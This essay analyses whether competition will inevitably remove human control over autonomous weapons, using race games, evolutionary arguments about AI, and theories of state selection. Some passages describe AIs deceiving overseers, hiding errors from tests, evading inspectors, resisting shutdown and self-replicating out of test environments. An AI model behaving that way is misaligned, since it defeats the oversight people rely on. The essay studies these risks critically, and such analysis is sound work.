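Teams do better if all of them work safely than if none do when ½ exceeds (1 − *r*)*s*/2, that is, when *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. Safety prevails through imitation only if it has a higher payoff than unsafe work in a population split evenly between the two, which requires *r* to exceed 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 50 per cent faster than safe ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, safety spreads without regulation. Between the thresholds, imitation leads teams to work unsafely although all of them would prefer the safe outcome. Adding teams widens this range, because a single unsafe team among many can take the prize.

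Han and colleagues find that, below 33 per cent, unsafe development is best for everybody and regulation could do harm. This result doesn't carry over well to weapons. Faster AI development can make all the competitors richer, but two armies that both speed up may gain nothing on each other.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models security as relative. A state's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that slows down for safety immediately loses ground, so all of them cut safety to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the payoff formula, which has no term for accidents and so resembles the worked game with *c* at zero. The paper justifies putting capability first on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is a future one. That argument is less convincing for a weapon that might shoot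 down its owner's aircraft as soon as it is deployed.

The scenario closest to military autonomy is in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle strategic choices. The model plays a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or accelerate, while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. But *GT-HarmBench* defines the scenario as a prisoner's dilemma, so it cannot show that real defence ministers face one.

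### Speed and crisis stability

In the worked game, *c* is the same whether one state delegates or both do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that. It distinguishes arms-race instability, in which one side's new weapons prompt the other to build more, from crisis instability, in which weapons give an advantage to whoever attacks before there is time to check the facts. In the Cold War, missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads increased the fear of a first strike, and with it the pressure to launch in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads landed.

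Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to create both dangers, because the weapons could give an advantage in speed and their parts are easy to get. The laser sensors that guide self-driving cars had fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and crude versions of the weapons need not meet a professional army's standards. But they note that the risk of friendly fire encourages armed forces to keep people in the chain.

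Suppose that delegating alone lowers a state's payoff by 0.5, but that when both sides delegate, machines reacting to machines increase the loss to 2.5. A lone Delegator now gets 3.5, each state gets −1.5 if both delegate, and a lone Keeper still gets −1. Each state would like to be the only one to delegate, but its best reply to a Delegator is to keep human control. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. If many states copied whichever policy did better, neither policy would take over, and with these numbers half the states would end up delegating. That contradicts the inevitability claim, but it isn't reassuring, because each state has a reason to delegate first and conspicuously in the hope that its rival will back down.

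Altmann and Sauer call autonomous weapons "bound to foment an arms race". Scharre, however, argues that military AI spending is growing far more slowly than in a real arms race and that the competition looks like an ordinary security dilemma, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). The same paper adds that arms races do not reliably cause war. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, a 2015 article by a drafter of an open letter calling for a ban, held that they make war more likely and more violent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars mostly reject calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, but accept that it could include one in military uses. If Scharre is right about the pace, governments have more time to observe their rivals and respond.

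In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes a situation as stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first when both want to avoid war. He argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are in their second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the worked game, a state with this confidence would lose less by being the lone Keeper. If its payoff in that position rises from −1 to 0, the upper threshold drops from 2 to 1, and it no longer needs to trust its rival once *c* is above 1. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test the argument yet, since the use of AI in nuclear forces is at an early stage.

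He has also questioned whether speed is always an advantage. NTI's *Risky Business*, a report on one of his seminars, records his point that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory or a faster defeat. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which he wrote with Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, warns that unintended escalation could become more likely because of machine speed and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. It also expects some uses of autonomy to give leaders more time in a crisis. A single value of *c* for all delegation is therefore too crude, since a state might sensibly delegate the analysis of radar data while leaving the decision to fire to people.

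### What the simple game leaves out

Governments don't know *c* when they choose. Horowitz describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. A government that estimates *c* at 0.8 when it is really 2.2 will delegate, although keeping control would have been better for it whatever its rival did. Governments could therefore give up human control by mistake, even where they would have kept it despite competition if they had estimated *c* correctly.

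States also differ in how much they care about accidents. Robert Work worried about a competitor more willing to delegate, and the game partly supports his concern. If a rival cares little about accidents and its *c* is 0.5, it will delegate whatever the other state does. A state whose own *c* is 1.5 then does best to delegate too, and both lose the payoff of 3 they could have had. Only a state with *c* above 2 would still refuse to delegate.

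Some of the harm from delegation falls on others. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer argues for regulation because the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh its military benefits. If the delegating state bore all of those risks and judged them correctly, it would hold back without regulation. But suppose the risks of delegation subtract 0.5 from the state's own payoff and 2 from its rival's, because an accidental war hurts both. Only the 0.5 affects its choice, so both delegate and each ends up with −1.5. The case for regulation is most persuasive in this situation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that under good arms control, each nation might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. The game supports that idea, since a state always does better when its rival keeps humans in control, whatever it does itself.

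Real rivals meet repeatedly, which can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose again that *c* = 0.5, and that a government gives each coming year half the weight of the year before. If both sides keep human control permanently, the government gets a total of 6 (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on). If it delegates and its rival does the same from the second year onwards, it gets 3.5 in the first year and the equivalent of 0.5 from all later years, a total of 4. The threat of retaliation therefore removes the incentive to delegate first, unless the first year's advantage wins the war and there are no later years.

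An online experiment gives some idea of whether people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played rival companies in pairs. Each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but increased their chance of losing everything if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

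The results cast doubt on whether raising *c* would preserve human control. The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. The findings about opponents and falling behind came from analyses they had not planned, and the players were members of the public, not officers. Still, if governments watch their rivals more closely than their own accident statistics, visible restraint by a rival may encourage more caution than a safety report would.

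None of this works unless states can see each other's restraint, and a state can hide delegation because the approval step may be no more than a software setting. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that secret development of autonomous weapons creates the conditions for an arms race. In the repeated game, a state that cheats undetected for two years gets 5.5, less than the 6 it would get by not cheating, but one that stays hidden for three years gets 6.25. Whether inspectors could catch a cheat in time therefore matters as much as the payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but they studied information about rivals' capabilities, in a model where teams never get the chance to punish a rival for cutting safety. Two governments could therefore reasonably want to publish their approval rules and keep the range of their missiles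 secret.

Finally, a state contains many players, and *c* can differ between them. Horowitz expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape how people use military AI more than the technology itself will. An air force may gain a faster weapon while a ministry has to explain an accident to an ally. If the officers who choose the weapon bear little of *c*, they may delegate even when the country as a whole would be better off keeping a person in control.

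## Natural selection applied to weapons

Game theory explains a race to delegate through governments' choices. Natural selection offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to choose badly. If the machines that need people least leave the most successors, human control could shrink from one generation of weapons to the next. People have compared machines with evolving species since Darwin's time, mostly as a figure of speech. The comparison supports the inevitability claim only if the same process operates on weapons. To argue that it does, one has to explain what is copied, how the copies vary, and who or what selects among them.

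### From Butler to military robots

The English novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote his forecast that machines will one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". People will then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich note that many such early predictions treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step up. Natural selection has no such direction, and it produced the tapeworm, which has lost its gut, as well as the human brain.

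In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the objection that machines don't reproduce. He pointed out that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, and that machines might likewise reproduce through people. Manuel DeLanda applied a similar image to military history in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), imagining a future robot historian who would regard human engineers much as we regard insects that pollinate flowers. This is a thought experiment about point of view, and it doesn't show that the engineers had no choice. Unlike bees, which have no say in which flowers should exist, defence ministries decide which weapons to order.

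P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), a popular book on military robots, uses the idea of evolution even more loosely. Singer treats the drones and bomb-disposal robots used in Iraq and Afghanistan as an early generation, like the Model T Ford. Cars "evolve" in the sense that their makers keep improving them. That figure of speech is harmless, but it implies nothing about who is in control.

The British strategist Kenneth Payne means evolution literally in *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), but he applies it to people. He argues that human strategy grew out of a psychology that natural selection shaped in ancestors who lived and fought in small groups. Since an AI has no such ancestry, he expects it to approach strategy differently. If anything, this is a reason to expect machines to lack the human drives for survival and status, unless they get them from something else.

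### Three conditions for natural selection

The fullest claim that the process itself applies to machines comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He relies on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their traits.
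2. Retention, which biologists usually call heredity: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

None of these mentions genes or living things. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Early browsers did little more than display simple pages. Chrome added features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, and more people downloaded it. Microsoft retired its own browser, Internet Explorer, in 2022 and now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

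He expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. They will vary because many developers will build them for different purposes, and he expects armed forces to want large AI projects of their own. They will resemble their predecessors because developers modify earlier versions, reuse data and designs, and imitate rivals. Retention requires only some similarity between versions, not exact copying. Fitness will differ because users adopt the systems that are accurate, cheap and useful. Users may also adopt a system that merely appears useful, or keep one because it is awkward to remove. For example, an AI built into a company's daily operations is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off.

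Evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and Hendrycks thinks that software could go through many generations in a short time. He then argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish in this sense, and that such AIs will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off.

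Rivalry between armed forces increases the pressure to automate weapons. Hendrycks imagines a war in which leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their machines if they make them more autonomous, but are certain to lose the war if they hold back while the enemy goes ahead. He says that rational leaders may take the risk, although it could end in human extinction.

Whether leaders should delegate depends on how much worse a loss of control would be than defeat. If the harm from defeat is 1 and the harm from a loss of control is *L*, holding back has an expected harm of 1, because it leads to defeat. Delegating carries a 10% chance of losing control, which contributes 0.1*L*. Because the enemy has delegated too, an evenly matched force might still lose half the time when its machines stay under control, which adds 0.45. Delegating is then better only if *L* is below 5.5. If it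 guaranteed victory whenever the machines stayed under control, the threshold would be 10. Most people would consider human extinction far more than 5.5 times as bad as losing a war, but leaders who expected defeat to mean their own deaths might not.

This example is about a choice under pressure, and no machine in it leaves more successors than another. Natural selection would come in later, for instance if other countries bought copies of the machines that had won. (Whether war also selects among armies and states is a separate question.)

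One objection is that people choose which AI to develop, as a farmer chooses which cattle to breed, so the selection is artificial. Hendrycks replies that people who are nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and writes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". On this view, a navy has little choice about buying a missile if it is the only one that can get past enemy defences.

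Even so, he thinks unprecedented cooperation between countries and companies could remove the competitive pressure and prevent the outcome he fears. His position is therefore weaker than the strict inevitability claim, and closer to the claim that competition will probably remove human control unless something stops it.

### The missing model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's paper contains no model. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked why anyone would announce such a figure without a model, when evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal ones. He wanted a model to include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and the fact that they can offer AIs contracts that reward good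 work, as employers do with people. If the AIs shirked completely, people might stop investing in them.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. To apply it to weapons, let *z* be 1 for a weapon that attacks without human approval and 0 for one that requires approval. Let *w* be the number of successors that a ministry orders for each weapon, and *W* the average of *w*. If successors have the same value of *z* as their predecessors, the average of *z* changes by Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W*. The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly autonomy is associated with having more successors.

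Suppose half the arsenal is autonomous, and the ministry orders three successors for each autonomous weapon and one for each weapon that requires approval. *W* is then 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the autonomous share rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent. Another round of the same orders brings it to 90 per cent. If the ministry instead reverses the two numbers, the autonomous share falls to 25 per cent after one round and 10 per cent after two.

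The equation holds in both cases because it takes the ministry's orders as given. Everything that matters for human control is contained in *w*, and Cowen objects that Hendrycks has no model of *w*. Showing that weapons satisfy Lewontin's conditions doesn't establish which weapons a ministry will order.

Cowen doubted that people generally want ruthless agents working for them, since he wouldn't want a ruthless research assistant. An army, by contrast, may well want a weapon to be ruthless towards the enemy, but it also wants the weapon to obey its officers. It therefore has reason to cancel a weapon that ignores orders, but it can do so only if it notices the problem. Hendrycks recalls that Volkswagen installed software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road. A weapon could similarly perform better in trials than in war, even if nobody had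 designed it to cheat, and the ministry would then order more of them because of the trial results.

### How Darwinian is a missile programme?

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but object that the conditions are too weak to support predictions about selfish machines. To show this, they use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales, from marginal cases of natural selection to full ones. In a full case, variation is plentiful, offspring closely resemble their parents, change proceeds mostly in small steps, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A computer virus that copies itself without mutating is a marginal case. So are empires, which can grow or shrink without producing offspring. Boudry and Friederich think one further scale matters most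 for AI, namely how far an intelligent agent directs the process.

A hypothetical navy wants to replace its anti-ship missile. An officer currently confirms each target over a radio link, but enemy jamming often cuts the link. One company offers a radio that is harder to jam. Its competitor offers a missile that selects its own target ship.

The two companies' proposals are the variation. Mutations in living things arise whether or not they would be useful, and most aren't. But the engineers at both companies know that jamming is the problem, so they never build the thousands of variants that wouldn't address it. Their foresight is still limited. If the missile uses machine learning to recognise ships, its makers may be unable to predict how it will react to an unfamiliar ship, and they will have to rely partly on trial and error.

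Inheritance is less like its biological counterpart, because missiles have no offspring and are destroyed when they work. A new missile inherits drawings, software, test results and the skills of the company's staff. Unlike an animal, it can also combine features from unrelated sources, such as the motor of an older missile and a camera chip developed for telephones. It may even descend from an enemy's weapon. In 1958 an American Sidewinder missile lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and Soviet engineers copied it to make the K-13.

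Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as designers borrow more freely across lineages, because the lines of descent become tangled. Borrowing can weaken human control or help preserve it. A navy can copy autonomous targeting from a rival whose other weapons are failures, but it can also copy a reliable way to call off an attack.

Engineers can also make large changes in a single step. In nature, each intermediate form usually has to survive and reproduce, so populations change gradually. A navy, however, can replace a weapon's entire guidance system between one model and the next. A loss of human control therefore need not be permanent. If autonomous targeting proves dangerous, engineers can restore the human approval step in the next model without retracing all the changes that removed it.

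The navy selects the missile based on its hit rate, range, price and legality. It may also favour a missile because the company's factory is in a minister's constituency. In that case the missile's success depends little on its own features, which makes the process less Darwinian on another of Godfrey-Smith's scales.

Battle results affect which weapons get built only through people's decisions. When a jammed missile misses and an autonomous one hits, manufacturers make fewer missiles of the first type only after someone reports the miss and the navy changes its order. People can respond quickly, as when engineers redesign drones for the front within weeks.

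### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich compare this sort of process to the domestication of animals. Biologists most often define domestication by who controls reproduction. By this definition, dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. The missile is completely domesticated, since people decide whether to build each copy.

Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The dogs vary, they inherit their temperaments, and some leave more offspring than others, so all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Yet the result is roughly the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks moves from a broad definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, to conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which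 nobody chooses.

They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and some of these dogs are dangerous even to their owners. If an armed force selects the AIs that are most lethal or best at homing in on targets, those AIs are domesticated too. The argument is a reason to doubt that weapons will come to pursue their own survival, but it gives no reason to think that armed forces will keep people in control of attacks.

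Competition can make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where passengers want safe flights and airlines compete on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Weapons differ from most products in that the people they endanger most are seldom the buyers. A navy has good reason to reject a missile that might turn back towards friendly ships. It has less reason to reject one that sometimes mistakes a foreign trawler for a warship, unless it would face legal penalties or public criticism for the mistake. Competition between arms makers may therefore improve the safety of the buyer's forces more than that of civilians.

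### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. The breeder scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication.

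A breeder scenario, in which humans control AI reproduction, may not last, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Any imperfect attempt at control selects most strongly for traits that help to escape it, which is how bacteria and pests have evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

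Suppose a thousand programs are copying themselves on a network, and one of them has a trait that hides it from inspectors. In each purge, the inspectors delete 90 per cent of the others, and the survivors then copy themselves until there are a thousand again. The ratio of ordinary programs to hidden ones starts at 999 to 1 and falls to about 100 to 1 after the first purge, 10 to 1 after the second and 1 to 1 after the third. After the fourth, about 91 per cent of the programs are hidden, although nobody designed them to spread.

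A fault doesn't spread through a stock of missiles the way resistance spreads through bacteria treated with antibiotics. If only one missile in a depot of a thousand has a fault that inspectors can't detect, and the navy scraps 90 per cent of the others, the factory builds the replacements from the drawings. It doesn't copy the faulty survivor, so still only one missile has the fault. The antibiotic analogy applies only where the survivors are the source of the next generation.

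They also argue that AI development differs from animal breeding in what it selects for. Farmers bred animals for meat or milk, which didn't make them better at escaping, and domestic animals have become easier to control over thousands of years. AI developers select for intelligence, which could also help a system deceive people and evade control. If intelligence and the ability to evade control increase together, developers may lose control of their systems by making them more intelligent.

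Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He agreed that the debate about AI risk had neglected evolution, but argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He also complained in a letter to the journal that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" (quoted in their *Reply to Boudry*, 2026). They answered that scientific uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, and also gave more specific reasons for concern.

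People choosing which AI weapons to develop further will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, because they can't understand what happens inside them. Rare but catastrophic failures may escape notice. For instance, if a missile attacks the wrong ship once in 10,000 firings, a trial of 100 firings has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The navy would approve the missile, and later models might inherit the fault.

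Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that breeders can keep control of reproduction without knowing how a trait works, but not that the results are safe. His own paper with Friederich mentions potatoes that breeding made poisonous. However, a hidden fault like the missile's persists because nobody has found it and, unlike a growing tendency to escape, need not get worse with each model.

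Müller and colleagues also fear that deceptive AIs could gain leverage over people and eventually the means to reproduce. Boudry denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic something else is more likely to survive and pass on its genes, whereas a deployed model's chances of being copied do not depend on deceiving anyone.

That is less certain for products that buyers select on test results. If a targeting program scored well because it hid its errors, and its maker built the next version from it, hiding errors would help the program spread. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would become Darwinian selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

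The most direct evidence for an approaching ecosystem scenario is that AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which systems did this without being explicitly told to, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed to the recent case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

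Such cases weaken the assumption that people will always control where AI systems run. They aren't yet evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge of the copying experiments. To evolve, the escaped copies would also have to differ from each other, pass on their differences and keep reproducing for many generations. Boudry accepts that this would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is.

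In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful, but say regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For a weapon, one could ask whether it can make a working copy without human action, whether the copies can differ, and whether anyone can find and stop them all. No missile can copy itself without human action, but some cyber weapons may be able to.

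### Autonomy without selfishness

Buyers may still select for autonomy without a full Darwinian process. The invented navy wants a missile that works despite jamming. If it buys one that selects ships by itself, that missile will also attack when nobody can call it off. The desired trait and the loss of control are linked even more closely here than intelligence and escape are. As long as jamming continues, buyers may favour the missiles that depend least on an operator each time they order more.

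Hendrycks is right that competition can leave such a buyer with few acceptable options. The company with the better radio might keep an officer in control, but if jamming defeats every radio, the navy may have to choose between autonomous missiles and ones that miss their targets. But competition favors only traits that help defeat the enemy. The navy has a reason to want a missile that finds ships without help, but no reason to want one that resists being switched off in the depot, so selection for autonomy doesn't imply selection for selfishness.

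The missile itself is a clear example, because it can carry out an attack on its own and ends the attack by blowing itself up. Hendrycks could answer that a worker bee also dies when it stings an intruder, yet it helps spread the genes it shares with its hive. A missile that hits its target may likewise help its design spread, because the navy orders more.

In this sense, though, a selfish missile is one that sells well. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate people into breeding them by producing floppy ears explains nothing beyond the fact that people like floppy ears.

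Hendrycks also counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it automates a task and leaves people without work. Any weapon that replaces its operator is therefore selfish by definition, but this doesn't show that it will deceive its owners or seek power. Those traits would spread only if they led to more copies of the weapon, and if a drone refused to land when ordered, its buyer would be more likely to cancel the contract than to order more.

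His example of the AI that is difficult to remove is more plausible for software that plans attacks than for missiles. Suppose every headquarters relies on the same planning system, and the staff who could do the work without it have retired. The army may keep renewing the system even if its commanders no longer trust it. The system would persist without any drive to survive, because it would be hard to replace, and people could still lose much of their control over what their forces do.

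A weapon that copied itself would meet the stricter conditions. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory, and the winners use its 3-D printers to produce offspring. People would have built the park, but they would no longer choose which robots reproduced. Robots that were better at protecting themselves and eliminating competitors would leave more offspring, so selfishness of the kind Hendrycks fears could evolve.

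A cyber weapon can reproduce without a factory. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, which limits their evolution, but an AI that rewrote its own code as it spread would produce copies that differed. Attempts to delete it would favour the versions that were hardest to find, as in the example of the hidden programs.

Competition gives a government only a weak reason to release such a weapon. The weapon might outlast the enemy's defences, but its makers couldn't be sure that later versions would keep attacking the same enemy. A government whose rival had released one would also gain little protection by releasing its own. Boudry suggests that defenders would instead need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt down the feral ones.

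## Natural selection applied to armed forces and states

A second Darwinian claim is about the organisations that buy and use the weapons. It holds that armies that keep people in charge of attacks will lose wars to armies that don't, and that the losing states will either disappear or copy the winners. This version requires war to select among armies and states roughly as natural selection does among animals, but it doesn't require missiles to resemble living things.

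### States as firms in a market

The idea comes mainly from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared states with firms in a market. A firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt whether or not its managers understand why, so the firms that remain tend to be those that happened to do something profitable. Waltz thought that competition eliminates states in a similar way. He also described a second process, socialisation, in which states imitate the habits of successful ones.

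In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022), Rendall traces this reasoning to economists of the 1950s who borrowed it from biology. They were answering critics who doubted that managers could make the calculations that economic theory assumed. One of them, Stephen Enke, pointed out that the houseflies inside a warm house on a cold night are no cleverer than the ones dying outside. A surviving firm may likewise have made a good decision for a bad reason. Waltz also wanted a theory that would work without clever leaders. John Mearsheimer, another theorist of great-power rivalry, quotes him in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) as telling a conference, "I don't like the word rationality. I'll admit it."

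Waltz's argument could support the inevitability claim even if governments don't behave as game theory assumes. In the race models, a government delegates control because it expects to gain. If Waltz is right, human control could shrink even if every government misjudged the effects of delegating, as long as the forces that delegated won more often. For this to happen, either defeat has to eliminate many states, or other states have to copy the winners and correctly choose delegation as the practice to copy.

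### How often states die

Tanisha Fazal noted in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that scholars often treated survival as the main goal of states but had never systematically studied how often states die. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *State Death*, she writes that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she adds that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

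Those deaths were spread over roughly 65 states, about a third as many as exist now, so the average state had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in any one year, which may be too low for selection to work.

Suppose that 0.67 per cent of states whose armies keep human control die each year, twice the rate of 0.33 per cent for states whose armies delegate it. If the two kinds are equally common at the start and none changes its policy, delegating states will make up 54 per cent of the survivors after fifty years. They would need more than 600 years to reach 90 per cent. Elimination alone is far too slow to matter, even with a large assumed disadvantage and the death rate of a violent period.

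States also died for reasons that had little to do with how their armies fought. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland, and Japan annexed Korea after wars with China and Russia. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden had conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran in 1940. If not, geography can outweigh most of what a government does, including its rules for approving attacks.

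Since 1945 conquest has become even rarer. Fazal's examples include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's failed attempt to absorb Kuwait in 1990. She also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States left their borders unchanged. She attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter and which the United States had the power to enforce.

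*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a book chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, disputes the evidence for that explanation. Lemke studied the developing world and included "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory as a state does but lack recognition. After 1945, state death became less likely there only for the contenders, although the norm is supposed to protect recognised states. This makes the reason for recognised states' survival less certain, though it doesn't mean that they now die often. A review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) says Lemke's findings fit a rule-based society of states better than they fit realism, Waltz's school.

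By Fazal's count, about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and she names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return. Defeat also doesn't always make the loser resemble the winner. Japan lost the Second World War and then, under American occupation, adopted a constitution that renounced war.

Waltz knew that states seldom die, but Rendall reports that he answered that the fitter ones "more often rise to the top". Rendall thinks this is a good reply, since a few great powers shape world politics more than all the small states do, just as a few supermarket chains matter more to the grocery trade than thousands of corner shops. But it changes the meaning of fitness from surviving to becoming and remaining powerful. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands dropped out of great-power competition but still exist.

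Waltz's reply supports a narrower claim about human control. If delegation wins wars, the strongest states may come to be those that delegate, while a state like Sweden that keeps its officers in charge loses influence but survives. The argument doesn't establish the strongest version of the inevitability claim, that no state can refuse to delegate for long. The result would still be alarming, because the great powers own most of the weapons.

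Rendall describes a second selection process inside each country. Voters in democracies tend to want security, and politicians who ignore them lose elections. A defence minister whose autonomous weapons killed the country's own soldiers might lose office long before the country lost a war. Rendall warns that competition between states can still outweigh this pressure, especially in authoritarian great powers.

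### Whether armed forces copy the winner

Since few states die, Waltz's theory relies mostly on emulation, in which an armed force copies the weapons or methods of a rival it thinks successful. Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, quote his claim that competing states "imitate the military innovations contrived by the country of greatest capability and ingenuity".

João Resende-Santos tested this idea on South America in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007). After Prussia defeated France in 1870–71, the French army was no longer the model to copy. Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, in 1885 and rebuilt its army on German lines. Argentina, which feared Chile, brought in German instructors around 1900. Brazil, which faced less threat, reformed later and hired a French mission after Germany's defeat in 1918. Resende-Santos concludes that states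 copy faster and more thoroughly when they are in greater danger, and that they choose the victors of major wars as their models.

These cases are good evidence for Waltz, and they make the lack of state deaths less of a problem for the inevitability claim. Fear of a neighbour was enough to make all three countries change their armies, without any of them being conquered first. One impressive victory by a force that had removed its officers from the loop could therefore spread the practice within a few years.

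Other innovations have spread much less evenly. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the differences with adoption-capacity theory. Whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on its financial cost, including whether civilian industry already makes the parts, and on how much the organisation has to change, for instance in whom it promotes, how it trains them and what it regards as its main job. Rich states are therefore better placed to adopt expensive innovations, and when deep change is needed, young organisations and those used to experimenting have an advantage over old ones with a fixed idea of their task.

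Aircraft carriers require both money and deep organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and a century later only a handful of navies fly jets from carriers. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while many newer groups did. Horowitz adds that a state unable to adopt an innovation can still ally with a state that has adopted it, look for a countermeasure or stay out of the contest.

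Delegation's place in this scheme varies with the weapon and the force. Targeting software is cheap to copy, and civilian companies make much of what it needs. A ship's crew that already uses an automatic gun needs little retraining to let it fire at more kinds of missile, but an air force run by pilots would have to give its most admired job to a machine. The theory therefore predicts that human control will erode first where the machine is cheap and threatens nobody's career, and that new forces will delegate sooner than old ones. This doesn't guarantee restraint, because an old force that can't adopt a useful innovation may lose.

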